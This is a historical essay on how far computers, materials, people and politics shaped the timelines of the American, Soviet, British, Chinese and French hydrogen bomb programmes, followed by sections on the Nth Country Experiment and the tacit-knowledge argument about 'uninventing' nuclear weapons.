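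By the end of February 1950, Ulam and Everett had found that the amount of tritium Teller was counting on would not ignite the fuel. Josephine Elliott, Françoise Ulam and Joan Houston did a second calculation with considerably more tritium, and the fuel still did not ignite. A new ENIAC calculation that spring and summer gave the same result. Fermi and Ulam then turned to the other half of the problem, whether the burning would spread if the fuel did ignite. Elliott and Miriam Planck did four calculations with different starting conditions, and each predicted a fizzle.

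Teller told the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, that these calculations were too simple to be trusted. Fermi replied that better ones would only confirm the result. Teller's objection had merit. The agreement between the hand and machine results was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both came from simplified versions of the same plan and could have shared its mistakes. A full calculation had to wait for the far more powerful computers of the late 1960s. But by the end of 1950 most of those who had studied the results no longer believed in the Super, and nobody ever made it work.

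This episode is the hardest to reconcile with the argument that computing delayed the bomb. In a matter of months, a few people with desk equipment cast serious doubt on a design that the laboratory had pursued for years, without the faster computer that everybody was waiting for. However, they had the plan prepared for the electronic machines and a method that was only about four years old, so it does not follow that anyone could have done the same in 1946.

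### The new concept

In January 1951 Ulam had a different idea for a hydrogen bomb. He took it to Bradbury and then to Teller, who was doubtful at first but soon adopted it. Ulam and Teller issued a joint internal report on 9 March. Within about a month Teller added a second essential part, and a younger colleague, Frederic de Hoffmann, made the first calculations to check it. Historians still argue about how to divide the credit.

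Neither Bethe nor Fitzpatrick credits a fast computer with any part in the invention. Ulam was studying fission weapons at the time, and Bethe took this as a sign that important ideas may not come from working directly on the main problem. Bethe, who had followed the programme closely, found the new concept about as surprising as the discovery of fission had been in 1939.

Turning the concept into a device required extensive calculations. The physicist John Wheeler set up a group at Princeton to help with them, but the Princeton computer was still unfinished, so the group used SEAC, a new machine at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. Other calculations ran on early models of UNIVAC, a commercial computer, and from the spring of 1952 on MANIAC. According to Bethe, these machines did in days what would have taken weeks on ENIAC, or months with the equipment Los Alamos had in 1947,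 but the work still required their full capacity.

The theorists ran into serious trouble in early 1952 but finished the design in June. In September Wheeler reported that the fuel would probably burn very well. On 1 November the United States tested the device, code-named Mike, on a Pacific island. The explosion released the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT and destroyed the island. Mike was an experimental device that no aircraft could have carried, but it proved that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

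Fast computers therefore mattered much more for developing the hydrogen bomb than for inventing it. Bradbury told Congress in 1953 that progress would have been impossible without them. Ulam and Teller found the new concept in 1951, when the first machine that could do the calculations for it was just coming into use. If they had found it in 1947, the designers might have waited years for such a machine.

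### Tritium, fission bombs, aircraft and people

The materials shortage that Fitzpatrick describes was mainly of tritium. The only practical source was the Hanford reactors, which were already making plutonium. Producing either material uses up neutrons, so making more tritium meant making less plutonium. In 1950 Teller and Wheeler calculated that a kilogram of tritium took as many neutrons to make as 80 kilograms of plutonium.

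In November 1945 Bradbury asked for a small supply of tritium for experiments, and remarked that at that rate it would take about 5,000 years to collect enough for one test of the Super. By 1947 the reactors had deteriorated badly and could not even meet the demand for plutonium, so they had little capacity to make more tritium. In 1948 the containers in which Hanford was making tritium leaked, and the laboratories involved were unsure who was responsible for what. Bradbury suggested that the Commission appoint a "tritium czar", but it never did. After Truman's announcement, one official estimated that a full test of the Super in 1952 would need several new reactors costing $150 million.

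The shortage of tritium was hard to separate from the shortage of computing. The Commission could not plan its reactors sensibly until Los Alamos had calculated how much tritium a Super would use. The optimistic reading of the ENIAC results had made the amount look modest, but the estimate kept rising during 1950. Better computers in 1946 might have shown much earlier that the Super was impractical because of the material it needed, but they would not have increased the supply of tritium. The new concept avoided the shortage because it no longer required a large supply.

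Fission weapons had priority over the hydrogen bomb for almost all other resources. The wartime bombs were inefficient and there were very few of them, so Bradbury set the laboratory to improving them. The two programmes competed for staff, punched-card machines and time on ENIAC. When Los Alamos gave more effort to the Super in 1950, Bradbury warned the Commission that fission weapons would progress more slowly. However, work on better fission bombs also helped the hydrogen bomb, which needed one as its trigger.

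Aircraft were a weaker constraint. The Super would have been so heavy that only the largest American bomber could have lifted it, and so powerful that the crew could not have escaped the blast. Officials discussed pilotless bombers and delivery by ship, and the Air Force began a project to convert one of its jet bombers. The delivery problem might have delayed a usable weapon, but it could not have delayed a test. The armed forces also showed little interest in the hydrogen bomb before the Soviet test, so they were not waiting for an aircraft to carry one.

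The shortage of theorists probably did more harm. The Theoretical Division fell from about 35 senior scientists in 1945 to eight in 1946, and had only 14 experienced weapon theorists in 1948. Most of those who left had gone back to universities. Teller left for Chicago in 1946 after Bradbury refused to promise either a large hydrogen bomb programme or a dozen fission tests a year. The division had 22 theorists by the end of 1949 and 35 a year later, but Teller still found it hard to recruit well-known physicists. Some had moral objections, and others disliked the secrecy and security checks.

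Los Alamos wanted computers partly to make up for these missing people. In August 1950 Teller and Wheeler wrote that theoretical analysis was the main bottleneck, and that "the shortage of the right men" was holding it up. They hoped the new computers would help if the laboratory could not find those men. A computer could replace a roomful of people with desk calculators, but people still had to choose which effects to include in a calculation, and the earlier work had gone wrong in that choice.

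### Ideas, people, machines or politics

In 1953 a congressional committee asked several scientists how much time the country had lost on the hydrogen bomb. Teller gave the most exact answer, four years and five months, from September 1945, when work had "practically stopped", to February 1950. By this account the cause was political, because the government had not ordered a serious effort and the laboratory had not made one. Wheeler also thought the project could have been four years further along. Von Neumann said it had resumed in 1950 almost exactly where it left off in 1946.

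Bethe replied that the work had never stopped. He estimated from the division's monthly reports that its theorists had split their time about equally between fission and fusion from 1946 to 1949. Teller's and Bethe's accounts differ less than they seem to, since half the time of a dozen people is a small effort.

Teller's record weakens the complaint. After a 1947 review of the work, he recommended delaying a decision on any large hydrogen bomb effort for about two years, until the necessary tests and calculations were done. He was also among the first to see that the Super needed better computers, so at the time he thought machines were at least part of the problem. His answer to Congress also did not distinguish between the Super and the design that worked, and four more years of effort before 1950 would almost certainly have gone into the Super.

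Bethe listed four requirements for a hydrogen bomb: the right idea, enough capable people, highly efficient fission bombs and fast computers. He thought the fission bombs were perhaps the most important, because the one used as a trigger had to meet much stricter demands than an ordinary weapon, and Los Alamos did not have the necessary skill until 1950 or 1951. He therefore argued that finding the right idea earlier would not have produced the bomb much sooner. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, from the 1954 hearing into Oppenheimer's security clearance, Bethe denied that there had been any delay, saying that in January 1950 there was no clear technical programme to follow.

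Bethe was partisan. He wrote the history in some anger, to defend Oppenheimer and Los Alamos against a book that accused them of delaying work on the hydrogen bomb, and he had hoped that the bomb would prove impossible. But his point about the fission trigger does not depend on his opinion of the people involved, and Teller's figure does not account for it.

Carson Mark, who led the Theoretical Division from 1947, put more weight on practical shortages. In his monthly reports he complained of too few staff and delays with ENIAC. He later linked the quick progress of 1951 and 1952 to the end of a "log-jam in computing resources". Yet he also recalled that the drawings of the Super "did not really change from 1945 to 1951", and slow computers were only part of the reason. In 1950 both Bethe and Fermi raised an idea that turned out to be an important element of the later concept, but Teller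 dismissed it.

Politics also delayed the hydrogen bomb, but some of that delay came from the lack of a good design. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb, on moral as well as technical grounds. In June 1951 it immediately welcomed the new Teller-Ulam design. Oppenheimer later testified that the committee would never have opposed the weapon if this design had been proposed in 1949.

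### Would faster machines have helped?

If a computer as powerful as MANIAC had been available in 1946, it would probably have shown within a year or two that the Super needed far too much tritium. Bethe accepted that more work could have ruled out the Super by the autumn of 1949, but he saw no reason to think that the idea for a workable bomb would have come any sooner.

Bethe describes Teller as desperate between October 1950 and January 1951, after calculations had cast doubt on the Super, and suggests that this desperation drove him to an invention he might not have made in calmer conditions. If so, the discouraging results helped to produce the new concept, and getting them earlier might have produced it earlier. Ulam had his idea less than a year after he and Everett got their first results. However, he was working on something else when it came to him, and in 1947 Los Alamos had far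 fewer people who might have had it. A single case also can't show how often a failed design leads to a good one.

Even on the hopeful view, the time saved would have been less than the four or five years the laboratory spent on the Super, because an earlier concept would still have needed a better fission bomb, more theorists and much more calculation. The lack of computing probably prolonged the laboratory's uncertainty about the Super, perhaps by several years, but delayed the hydrogen bomb itself by less, possibly not at all. Fitzpatrick's cautious version of the argument fits the evidence better than the strong one.

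The Americans also did not know until the spring of 1951 whether any practical hydrogen bomb was possible, an uncertainty that no later programme shared. When a design failed in calculation, they could not tell whether to improve it, look for a different one or give up, and Bethe still hoped for proof that they should give up. Computers could test the designs they had but could not show that a better one existed. After November 1952 every other government knew that a workable design existed, so its physicists could treat a failed calculation as a reason to try another. That knowledge may help to explain how quickly some later states followed.

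## The Soviet, British, Chinese and French hydrogen bombs

Between 1955 and 1968, four more states tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb sets off a separate fusion stage. The United States kept secret the key idea that Ulam and Teller had found in 1951, so the others had to rediscover it. Their computing resources ranged from rooms of people with desk calculators to one of the fastest machines in the world. France owned that machine but took the longest, so computing power probably did not set the pace.

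| Country | First fission test | First two-stage test | Interval | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | ENIAC, then SEAC, UNIVAC and MANIAC |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 30 to 40 people with desk calculators, Strela from 1954 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 15 May 1957 | 4 years 7 months | Ferranti Mark 1*, IBM 704 from 1957 |
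| China | 16 October 1964 | 28 December 1966 | 2 years 2 months | A few domestic machines, including the J501 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | IBM Stretch |

Published intervals differ because writers count different tests. Pierre Billaud, who directed the French design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, gives the Soviet Union four years, but he counts a single-stage bomb tested in August 1953. China's interval is often given as 32 months, which runs to its full-power test of 17 June 1967, but a test at deliberately reduced power in December 1966 had already used the two-stage design. Britain's first attempt fell well short of its expected power, and it did not pass a megaton until 8 November 1957. China's interval is the shortest and France's the longest whichever tests one counts.

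### Desk calculators and Strela

The Soviet Union began without electronic computers. In 1948 it set up a laboratory in Moscow under the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov to calculate the power of nuclear explosions. The physicist Lev Landau said that doing so would be a scientific feat. Alexander Samarskii (1996) recalled in *Direct calculation of explosive power* that the country had almost no specialists in numerical methods, so the laboratory trained its own. Three researchers and a group of human computers had their first results in less than a year. They later found how to split one calculation among 30 to 40 people working at the same time.

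From 1951 to 1953 the laboratory calculated a series of versions of Sloika, a single-stage design. The version tested in August 1953 was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and roughly a fifth of its energy came from fusion. Samarskii reports that the calculations matched the test well. Teller had proposed a similar design in 1946. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) lists the difficulty of calculating that design among its drawbacks for the Americans, along with its limited power and great size. The Soviet mathematicians did a comparable calculation by hand.

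Strela, the first computer at Tikhonov's institute, began operating in 1954. It performed 2,000 operations a second and could store 1,024 numbers. Samarskii says it produced results much faster, and its calculations for the two-stage bomb agreed well with the tests of autumn 1955. But Soviet physicists found the key idea for that bomb in March and April 1954, while the mathematicians were still getting their first programs to run.

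The date comes from *The Race Accelerates* (1996) by German Goncharov, a theorist in the programme, who traces much of the delay to two other designs. Groups at five institutes worked on the Tube, the Soviet version of the Super, and gave it up only around the end of 1953. In November of that year the government ordered a more powerful Sloika, which the physicist Andrei Sakharov had rashly promised after the August test. The theorists soon saw that it had little potential, but the decree obliged them to keep working on it. The government postponed the test of this bomb only in July 1955.

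Goncharov (1997) argues in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, a longer version of this history, that the ideas could develop only once both countries had reached "a high level of mathematical modeling". This supports the need for calculation more strongly than the need for computers, because up to the spring of 1954 the Soviet Union had reached that level almost entirely with trained people, new numerical methods and desk calculators.

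### Britain

Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, after the American tests of that spring. William Cook directed the work at Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory. The laboratory's main computer was at first a Ferranti Mark 1*, a British commercial machine, and in 1957 the laboratory acquired a faster IBM 704. The first test, also in 1957, was disappointing but led to a successful design within six months. Because the new computer arrived that same year, the dates alone cannot show how much it contributed.

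Britain had other advantages whose effects are just as hard to separate from those of its computers. Some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. Britain also collected fallout from other countries' tests, which can reveal something about the bombs. Billaud regretted that France had not set up the means to do the same.

### A hundred days in Shanghai

In December 1960, nearly four years before its first fission test, China set up a separate group to work on the theory of the hydrogen bomb, so that the work would not distract the designers of the fission bomb. The group grew to nearly 40 people (Zhang 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*). In January 1965 it merged with the weapon designers, and the next month the government set a target of 1968 for testing a one-megaton bomb light enough for a missile.

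The theorists then went through much the same failures as the Americans and the Russians. They tried a design resembling the Super and dropped it after many computer simulations. They also returned to a layered design like Sloika, which had already been judged a dead end after a year's study. To find out what other countries had done, they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library. The only useful thing they found was a sentence mentioning a "brilliant idea" of Teller's, with no hint of what it was.

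In late September 1965 the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 researchers went to Shanghai to use the J501 computer. It was so unreliable that the physicists had to check each calculation by hand. They worked in shifts around the clock for nearly 100 days. They had been assigned to improve the layered bomb, but Yu thought they needed a more general solution.

A computer run predicted an explosion of three megatons because a programmer, Liu Yuqin, had entered a wrong figure for the fuel. The result was worthless as a prediction, but it showed the group what a successful design would have to achieve. On 29 October Yu explained the key idea to a colleague, and computer runs on 1 and 2 November supported it. Another team then took a week to write a program that checked a critical part of the scheme. Such a program usually took one or two months.

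An unreliable computer helped China find the key idea and test it quickly. Zhang gives at least as much weight to Yu's four years of earlier work on the physics. Yu had also spent days and nights reading the printouts himself to find out why the layered design kept falling short.

China was also short of materials. In July 1965 the ministry in charge reported that the country had no plutonium or tritium. The layered bomb could have reached a megaton with some plutonium, but the designers did not expect to have any until 1968. They could build the new design without waiting for plutonium, just as the American design had removed the need for large amounts of tritium.

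After November 1965 the obstacles were mostly practical. The designers needed more than three months of experiments to settle the trigger, and some parts were hard to manufacture. The Cultural Revolution, which began in May 1966, then delayed the design. Yu later said that it might have disrupted the programme much more if the deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, had hesitated to adopt the new design in December 1965.

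### France and its fast computer

France, by contrast, had an excellent computer but little official support. The IBM Stretch at Limeil was hundreds of times faster than Strela, although the US government refused to sell France even larger machines. The French also knew that hydrogen bombs worked, what fuel they used, and roughly how large and powerful the American ones in Europe were. Billaud lists this knowledge and the computers as advantages that the Americans lacked in 1948.

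The French Defence Ministry refused to pay for research on the hydrogen bomb, because it was worried about the cost and wanted fission warheads for its aircraft and submarines first. President de Gaulle confirmed that choice in 1963. He changed his mind after realising that China might develop a hydrogen bomb before France, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968. By September 1967 only about 20 scientists and engineers had worked on the problem, many of them alongside other duties.

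In June 1965 the scientists at Limeil quarrelled over whether computing was holding them back. The head of the fusion group blamed the computer programs and wanted all the centre's computing power for writing a new one. Billaud thought they lacked a concept, and removed him. Billaud is not a neutral source, since he lost his post in 1966 and wrote partly to dispute who deserved credit for the bomb. But two tests that autumn support his view. They were disappointing for fusion research but confirmed that the existing programs and data were sound.

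Michel Carayol, an engineer at Limeil, had the key idea in April 1967. As in Shanghai, one clue was an odd computer result, an effect that his colleague Joseph Crozier had noticed in some calculations but could not explain. Bernard Lemaire explained it, and Carayol worked out how to use it. Carayol described his design in a note so short and modest that almost nobody took it seriously. Billaud admits that he did not either. Luc Dagens, who led the theoretical work, believed in the design but carried on with his own.

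The idea went unused for five months. At a meeting in early September, it was added to the list of designs to be tested the next summer, along with two by Dagens. Two weeks later, word arrived from William Cook, who had been talking to the French military attaché in London. His brief information was enough for the French to recognise that Carayol was right and drop the other designs. Billaud believes that Cook acted with his government's approval, to soften French opposition to Britain's joining the Common Market, and estimates that the tip saved one or two months. Senior managers had been unable to judge the idea, partly because none of those directly in charge was a nuclear physicist.

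### Before and after the key idea

Participants' accounts date the key idea in every programme except the British one, so the intervals for those programmes can be divided in two at that date. The figures are in months and rounded.

| Country | From first fission test to key idea | From key idea to first two-stage test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68 | 20 |
| Soviet Union | 55 | 20 |
| China | 12 | 14 |
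| France | 86 | 17 |

Once a country had the key idea, it needed between 14 and 20 months to test a bomb, whatever computers it had. Nearly all the difference between the fastest and slowest programmes arose earlier, while they were still looking for the idea. A faster computer may have saved some months after the idea was found. France did its real development work in 11 months, from September 1967 to August 1968, less than any of the others. But by then it also had a clear goal and an established weapons organisation, so its computer does not fully explain the speed.

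The first column understates how long China took, because its theorists had been at work since 1960 and needed nearly five years in all. The column also includes years when some governments had hardly asked for a hydrogen bomb. Once leaders made the bomb urgent, the search took about 13 months in the United States, nine in China and 15 in France. The Soviet search took four years after the government gave the programme high priority in February 1950, and most of the effort during that time went into Sloika and the Tube.

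Political priority therefore explains much of the French delay, as Billaud argues, but it could not guarantee that theorists would find the right ideas. In China it brought two groups of theorists together and gave them time on a computer. In France it also led to dismissals and constant demands for news, which Billaud thinks made people less willing to argue. The Soviet decree of 1953 gave strong political support to the wrong design.

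Spies and allies passed on less information than one might expect. By 1948, Soviet intelligence had material from Klaus Fuchs that, in hindsight, contained part of the key idea. Goncharov writes that the physicists treated that part as a backup because it looked more complicated than their preferred scheme, and never analysed it. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed in *The Nuclear Express* that a different spy at Los Alamos later gave Moscow the secret. *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (Physics Today, 2008) reported that historians called their case sketchy. Wellerstein and Geist find nothing in the Soviet documents to support such a theft. They add that the security services would have had strong reason to publicise one, since it would have discredited Sakharov, who became a dissident. They think it more likely that years of work on Sloika led the Soviet physicists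 to the answer.

China says it built its bomb without foreign help, and Moscow did withdraw its promised assistance in 1959. But the layered model its theorists studied was Soviet, and Zhang could not establish how they got it. Zhang also mentions accounts that Fuchs, by then in East Germany, met Qian Sanqiang, a leader of the Chinese programme, in 1959. If Fuchs did pass anything on, it probably concerned the version of the Super that China later abandoned.

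### Knowing that it can be done

The American tests showed every later programme that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and the effect of that knowledge is clearest in the Soviet case. The Soviet leadership took the Mike test of November 1952 as a reason to hurry with Sloika. By the time of the much-publicised American test of 1 March 1954, the Soviet physicists had given up the Tube and begun to doubt that Sloika could be made much more powerful. They concluded from the test that the Americans must have found something else, and within weeks they had the key idea themselves.

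Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible thus helped most when a programme had already ruled out the obvious designs, but it did not show which design would work. According to Wellerstein and Geist, Soviet scientists were unsure even after their own success whether American bombs worked the same way. France knew from the start of its programme that a hydrogen bomb was possible and still took more than seven years to find the idea, though few people were looking for most of that time.

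Four later programmes are too few to measure how much each of these causes mattered, because the causes changed together. States that started later had more published physics and more foreign tests to learn from, and they usually had better computers. The closest comparison is between China and France, which worked on the problem in the same years and both knew that a solution existed. France had a much better computer, while China had more theorists on the problem and far stronger political support. China finished 20 months earlier, despite testing its first fission bomb more than four years after France. This is good evidence that a powerful computer was not enough to make a programme fast, but it does not show how either country would have fared with the other's computer.

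The cases also don't show whether a state could have built a two-stage bomb without any electronic computer. The Soviet Union built Sloika without one, but all five countries had at least one by the time they tested a two-stage bomb.

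## Can newcomers design a weapon from published sources?

The programmes described so far employed hundreds or thousands of people. Nearly all these programmes made fissile material and designed weapons at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their histories how difficult the design would be on its own. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tried to find out by asking a few young physicists to design a fission bomb from published sources. They succeeded on paper, with about three person-years of work. Almost 30 years later, two sociologists argued that building nuclear weapons depends so heavily on practical experience that the world could partly lose the ability to build them.

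### The Nth Country Experiment

Until 1960, American intelligence analysts worried about which country would be the fourth to get nuclear weapons. After France tested a bomb that year, they began to discuss the "Nth country problem", because nobody knew how many more would follow. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits Pentagon officials with the idea of an experiment, but the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, writes that more needs to be learned about why the Livermore laboratory in California sponsored it.

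Livermore began the experiment in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. None of them knew how nuclear weapons were designed. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the physicists, working part-time, took three.

Their task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon that, even in small numbers, would give a small country real influence in its foreign relations. They could use published literature and unclassified technical help, including the laboratory's computers. They had to avoid classified information, but they held security clearances because under American law any weapon design they produced would be secret as soon as they wrote it down.

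When the physicists wanted to run a test, they described it in writing. An intermediary passed the description to weapon designers, who calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. The physicists never learned who these designers were. They also communicated with the committee overseeing the experiment only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

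The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the harder of the two wartime types. They acknowledged they could have finished a uranium gun-type design much sooner, but they thought implosion had more potential and found it a more appealing problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who wrote a critique of the experiment, thought the choice was logical for scientists but noted that a government might care more about quick results. Three person-years may therefore overstate the work needed for the simplest design.

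Dobson and Selden had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report a year later. The design had its "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The laboratory withheld the result from them and sent them to brief other weapons laboratories, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, in the style of a television news programme. James Frank, an experienced weapon designer who had edited their report, told them only after their last briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as Hiroshima.

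The physicists compared their position with that of wartime Los Alamos, which had far more people, some of the best physicists in the world and the motivation of a war. Their own advantages were knowing that a bomb was possible and having a large literature on the relevant physics and engineering published since 1945.

### What the experimenters did not have to do

Nobody built the bomb. Nautilus mentions a few controlled explosions during the work, but the hypothetical test was only a calculation. The final report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the parts, though no machinist tried to make them.

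The physicists also assumed that their imaginary country had the plutonium, explosives plants, workshops and a test site. Three people could do the design work only because they assumed that a much larger organisation would do everything else. In an appendix to the report, C. R. Henry estimated the country's costs and found that the major expense was producing the plutonium. A typical estimate was $60 million for the plants to produce it, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

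The arrangement for tests probably helped the physicists more than it first appears. Professional weapon designers answered their test requests, and the answers came without broken instruments, spoiled parts or ambiguous measurements. A real newcomer would have to build the test equipment, learn to use it, and work out whether a strange result came from the design or from the measurement. But the physicists still had to know which tests to ask for.

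They were also unusually able. When someone asked during the briefings whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not, because the laboratory was selective about its physicists and even more selective about its postdoctoral researchers. He put all three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

The public record is too thin to check the result. The Department of Energy has removed the bibliography, most of the design and the conclusions about whether the design was practicable. It has also removed the details of what the physicists called possible security leaks, at the laboratory and in the open literature, so outsiders cannot judge how far the design came from published sources. The evidence that the design would have worked is the word of Frank and of officials who knew of the classified results. They had little obvious reason to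 exaggerate, since the result meant that secrecy about weapon design gave less protection than the government might have hoped.

If the officials' judgement was right, the experiment's single success is enough to show that capable physicists could produce a plausible design for a first fission bomb without classified documents or previous weapons experience. Nautilus goes too far in concluding that a country needs little more than a library, metal parts and electronics to design a nuclear weapon, because the experiment tested three carefully selected Americans with a first-rate laboratory's library and computers.

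### The argument that weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they wrote, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A country could develop them again, but it would have to reinvent much of what earlier designers had known. The evidence comes from the wartime project, the later spread of nuclear weapons, and interviews with American designers. It also appears in a chapter by MacKenzie in *Knowing Machines*.

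The wartime physicists badly underestimated the work of building a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough material. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, that autumn, called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

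Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of at Hanford. Much of the rest came from practical work that had looked trivial. For example, the physicists had expected to buy a suitable gun from the armed forces, but had to design most of it themselves. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists used to handling small specimens to study the first tiny samples of plutonium. Its theorists at first approached implosion too mathematically, and got much of their physical understanding of it from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion.

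Later programmes benefited from American experience, but none was quicker than the American programme. The dates below are from MacKenzie, who counts the Soviet programme from 1945, when it became an all-out effort.

| Country | Start of development | First fission test | Interval | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 years | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | Detailed description from Klaus Fuchs |
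| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 years | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 years | No extensive personal contact |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 years | No extensive personal contact |

The Soviet case is the most telling of these, because the designers set out to copy the American plutonium bomb from Fuchs's description. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said his scientists and engineers had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. They were also inexperienced in manufacturing, and in 1948 the government brought in a senior mechanical engineer to take charge of it. Britain had people who had worked on the original bomb, yet it too had many practical problems and ended up with a significantly different design.

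The interviews covered weapon design in the late 1980s, when the laboratories had some of the fastest computers in the world. Their simulation programs, called codes, had between 100,000 and a million lines. Even so, the designers said the codes left out major pieces of physics, and they counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured explosive power was within 25 percent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers therefore needed judgement about which parts of a code to trust, which they acquired over years of working with senior colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook on weapon design and found it impossible.

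A newcomer with the right background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. The interviewees estimated that the United States had between 50 and 70 experienced designers in the late 1980s. One estimated that the number had peaked at 80, around 1976.

Manufacturing depended on judgement as well. The factories could not discard or fully test every part with a small scratch, so they sent reports on the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. Livermore handled 150 to 200 such reports a month for each type of weapon. Written instructions never covered everything, and plant workers learned to fill the gaps.

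### How far the evidence supports them

The long development times are weaker evidence than they look, as the two sociologists admit. Every national programme in the table had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. The governments also differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb and what they could spend on it. The Nth Country Experiment covered design without material production, and its three person-years were far less labour than any of these programmes used. Most of the programmes' time must have gone on work other than finding a basic design, which could have included engineering and manufacture as well as producing material.

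Livermore's early years are a better test, since it could draw on the American stock of fissile material. Its staff had access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but few had designed a weapon before and the two laboratories got on badly. Its first two tests, in 1953, both fizzled, and one left the bomb's tower standing. Its first successful test was in March 1955. Dennis takes this as evidence that well-trained people with all the documents could still fail for lack of experience.

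But Livermore had deliberately departed from the Los Alamos designs. Foreign programmes had even less contact with experienced designers, yet their first tests all seem to have worked. This counts against the idea that people can build a bomb only by learning from those who have already done it. Inexperienced people could evidently succeed if they worked carefully on a conservative design, but were more likely to fail if they tried to improve on it straight away.

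The designers' testimony has a different weakness, which is that their laboratories had a motive to say that codes could not replace tests and experienced people. In the late 1980s the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie replies that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computer specialists claim that the codes were enough, though they might have been expected to defend them.

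This answers the charge of self-interest, but most of the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, where small changes can have large effects. Simpler, larger weapons tolerate more error, and how much their design depends on judgement is more open to dispute. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published in the Independent, Mackenzie and Spinardi accepted that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

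Machines now also do some of the work that once required skilled people. By the mid-1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. A civil nuclear industry gives people practice in some of the skills used in weapons work, including handling fissile material and calculating how neutrons behave in it. A country that gave up its weapons would still know that they were possible, and this knowledge alone would make a second attempt easier than the first.

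Dennis treats missing tacit knowledge as something that delays a weapons program but doesn't prevent it, and cites North Korea as a determined state that was hard to stop. The delay is useful because it gives other governments time for diplomacy or economic pressure.

The historical record fits this milder position better than the stronger claim implied by the word "uninvented". The Soviet Union, France and China all recreated the skills they lacked, each within about nine years, including the time needed to make the material. More recently, Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that making disarmament hard to reverse means "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, including its materials and institutions as well as its tacit knowledge.

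### American laboratories without nuclear tests

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, which provided a practical check on the designers' claims. Their laboratories still had to certify every year that the existing weapons were safe and would work, but they could no longer explode one to find out.

*How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, a 2015 essay by the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson for the Institute for Advanced Study, describes how the laboratories came to accept this. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited their directors to argue for more tests in front of three physicists who supported a ban. The meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one of them offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories kept the same resources. The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, cost $4.5 billion a year at first and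 more than $8 billion by 2015.

Much of the money went on computers and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. By 2012 the laboratories' computers were at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1992. Designers could run hundreds of simulations to find which uncertainties mattered most, and better physics in the codes reduced the number of values they had to adjust to match past tests. But they still checked the codes against the results of old tests, so American simulation depended on more than 1,000 nuclear explosions that no newcomer would have carried out.

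The programme also needed people who could interpret the simulations, but the end of testing had removed the usual way of training them. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an anthropological study of Los Alamos, describes how newcomers used to learn by working with experienced staff on one test after another, each of which could take several years to prepare. After 1992 the staff studied ageing weapons instead of designing new ones. "We are assessors," one of them told McNamara. A senior designer complained that the annual certification was a paper exercise and asked who would certify the experts' replacements.

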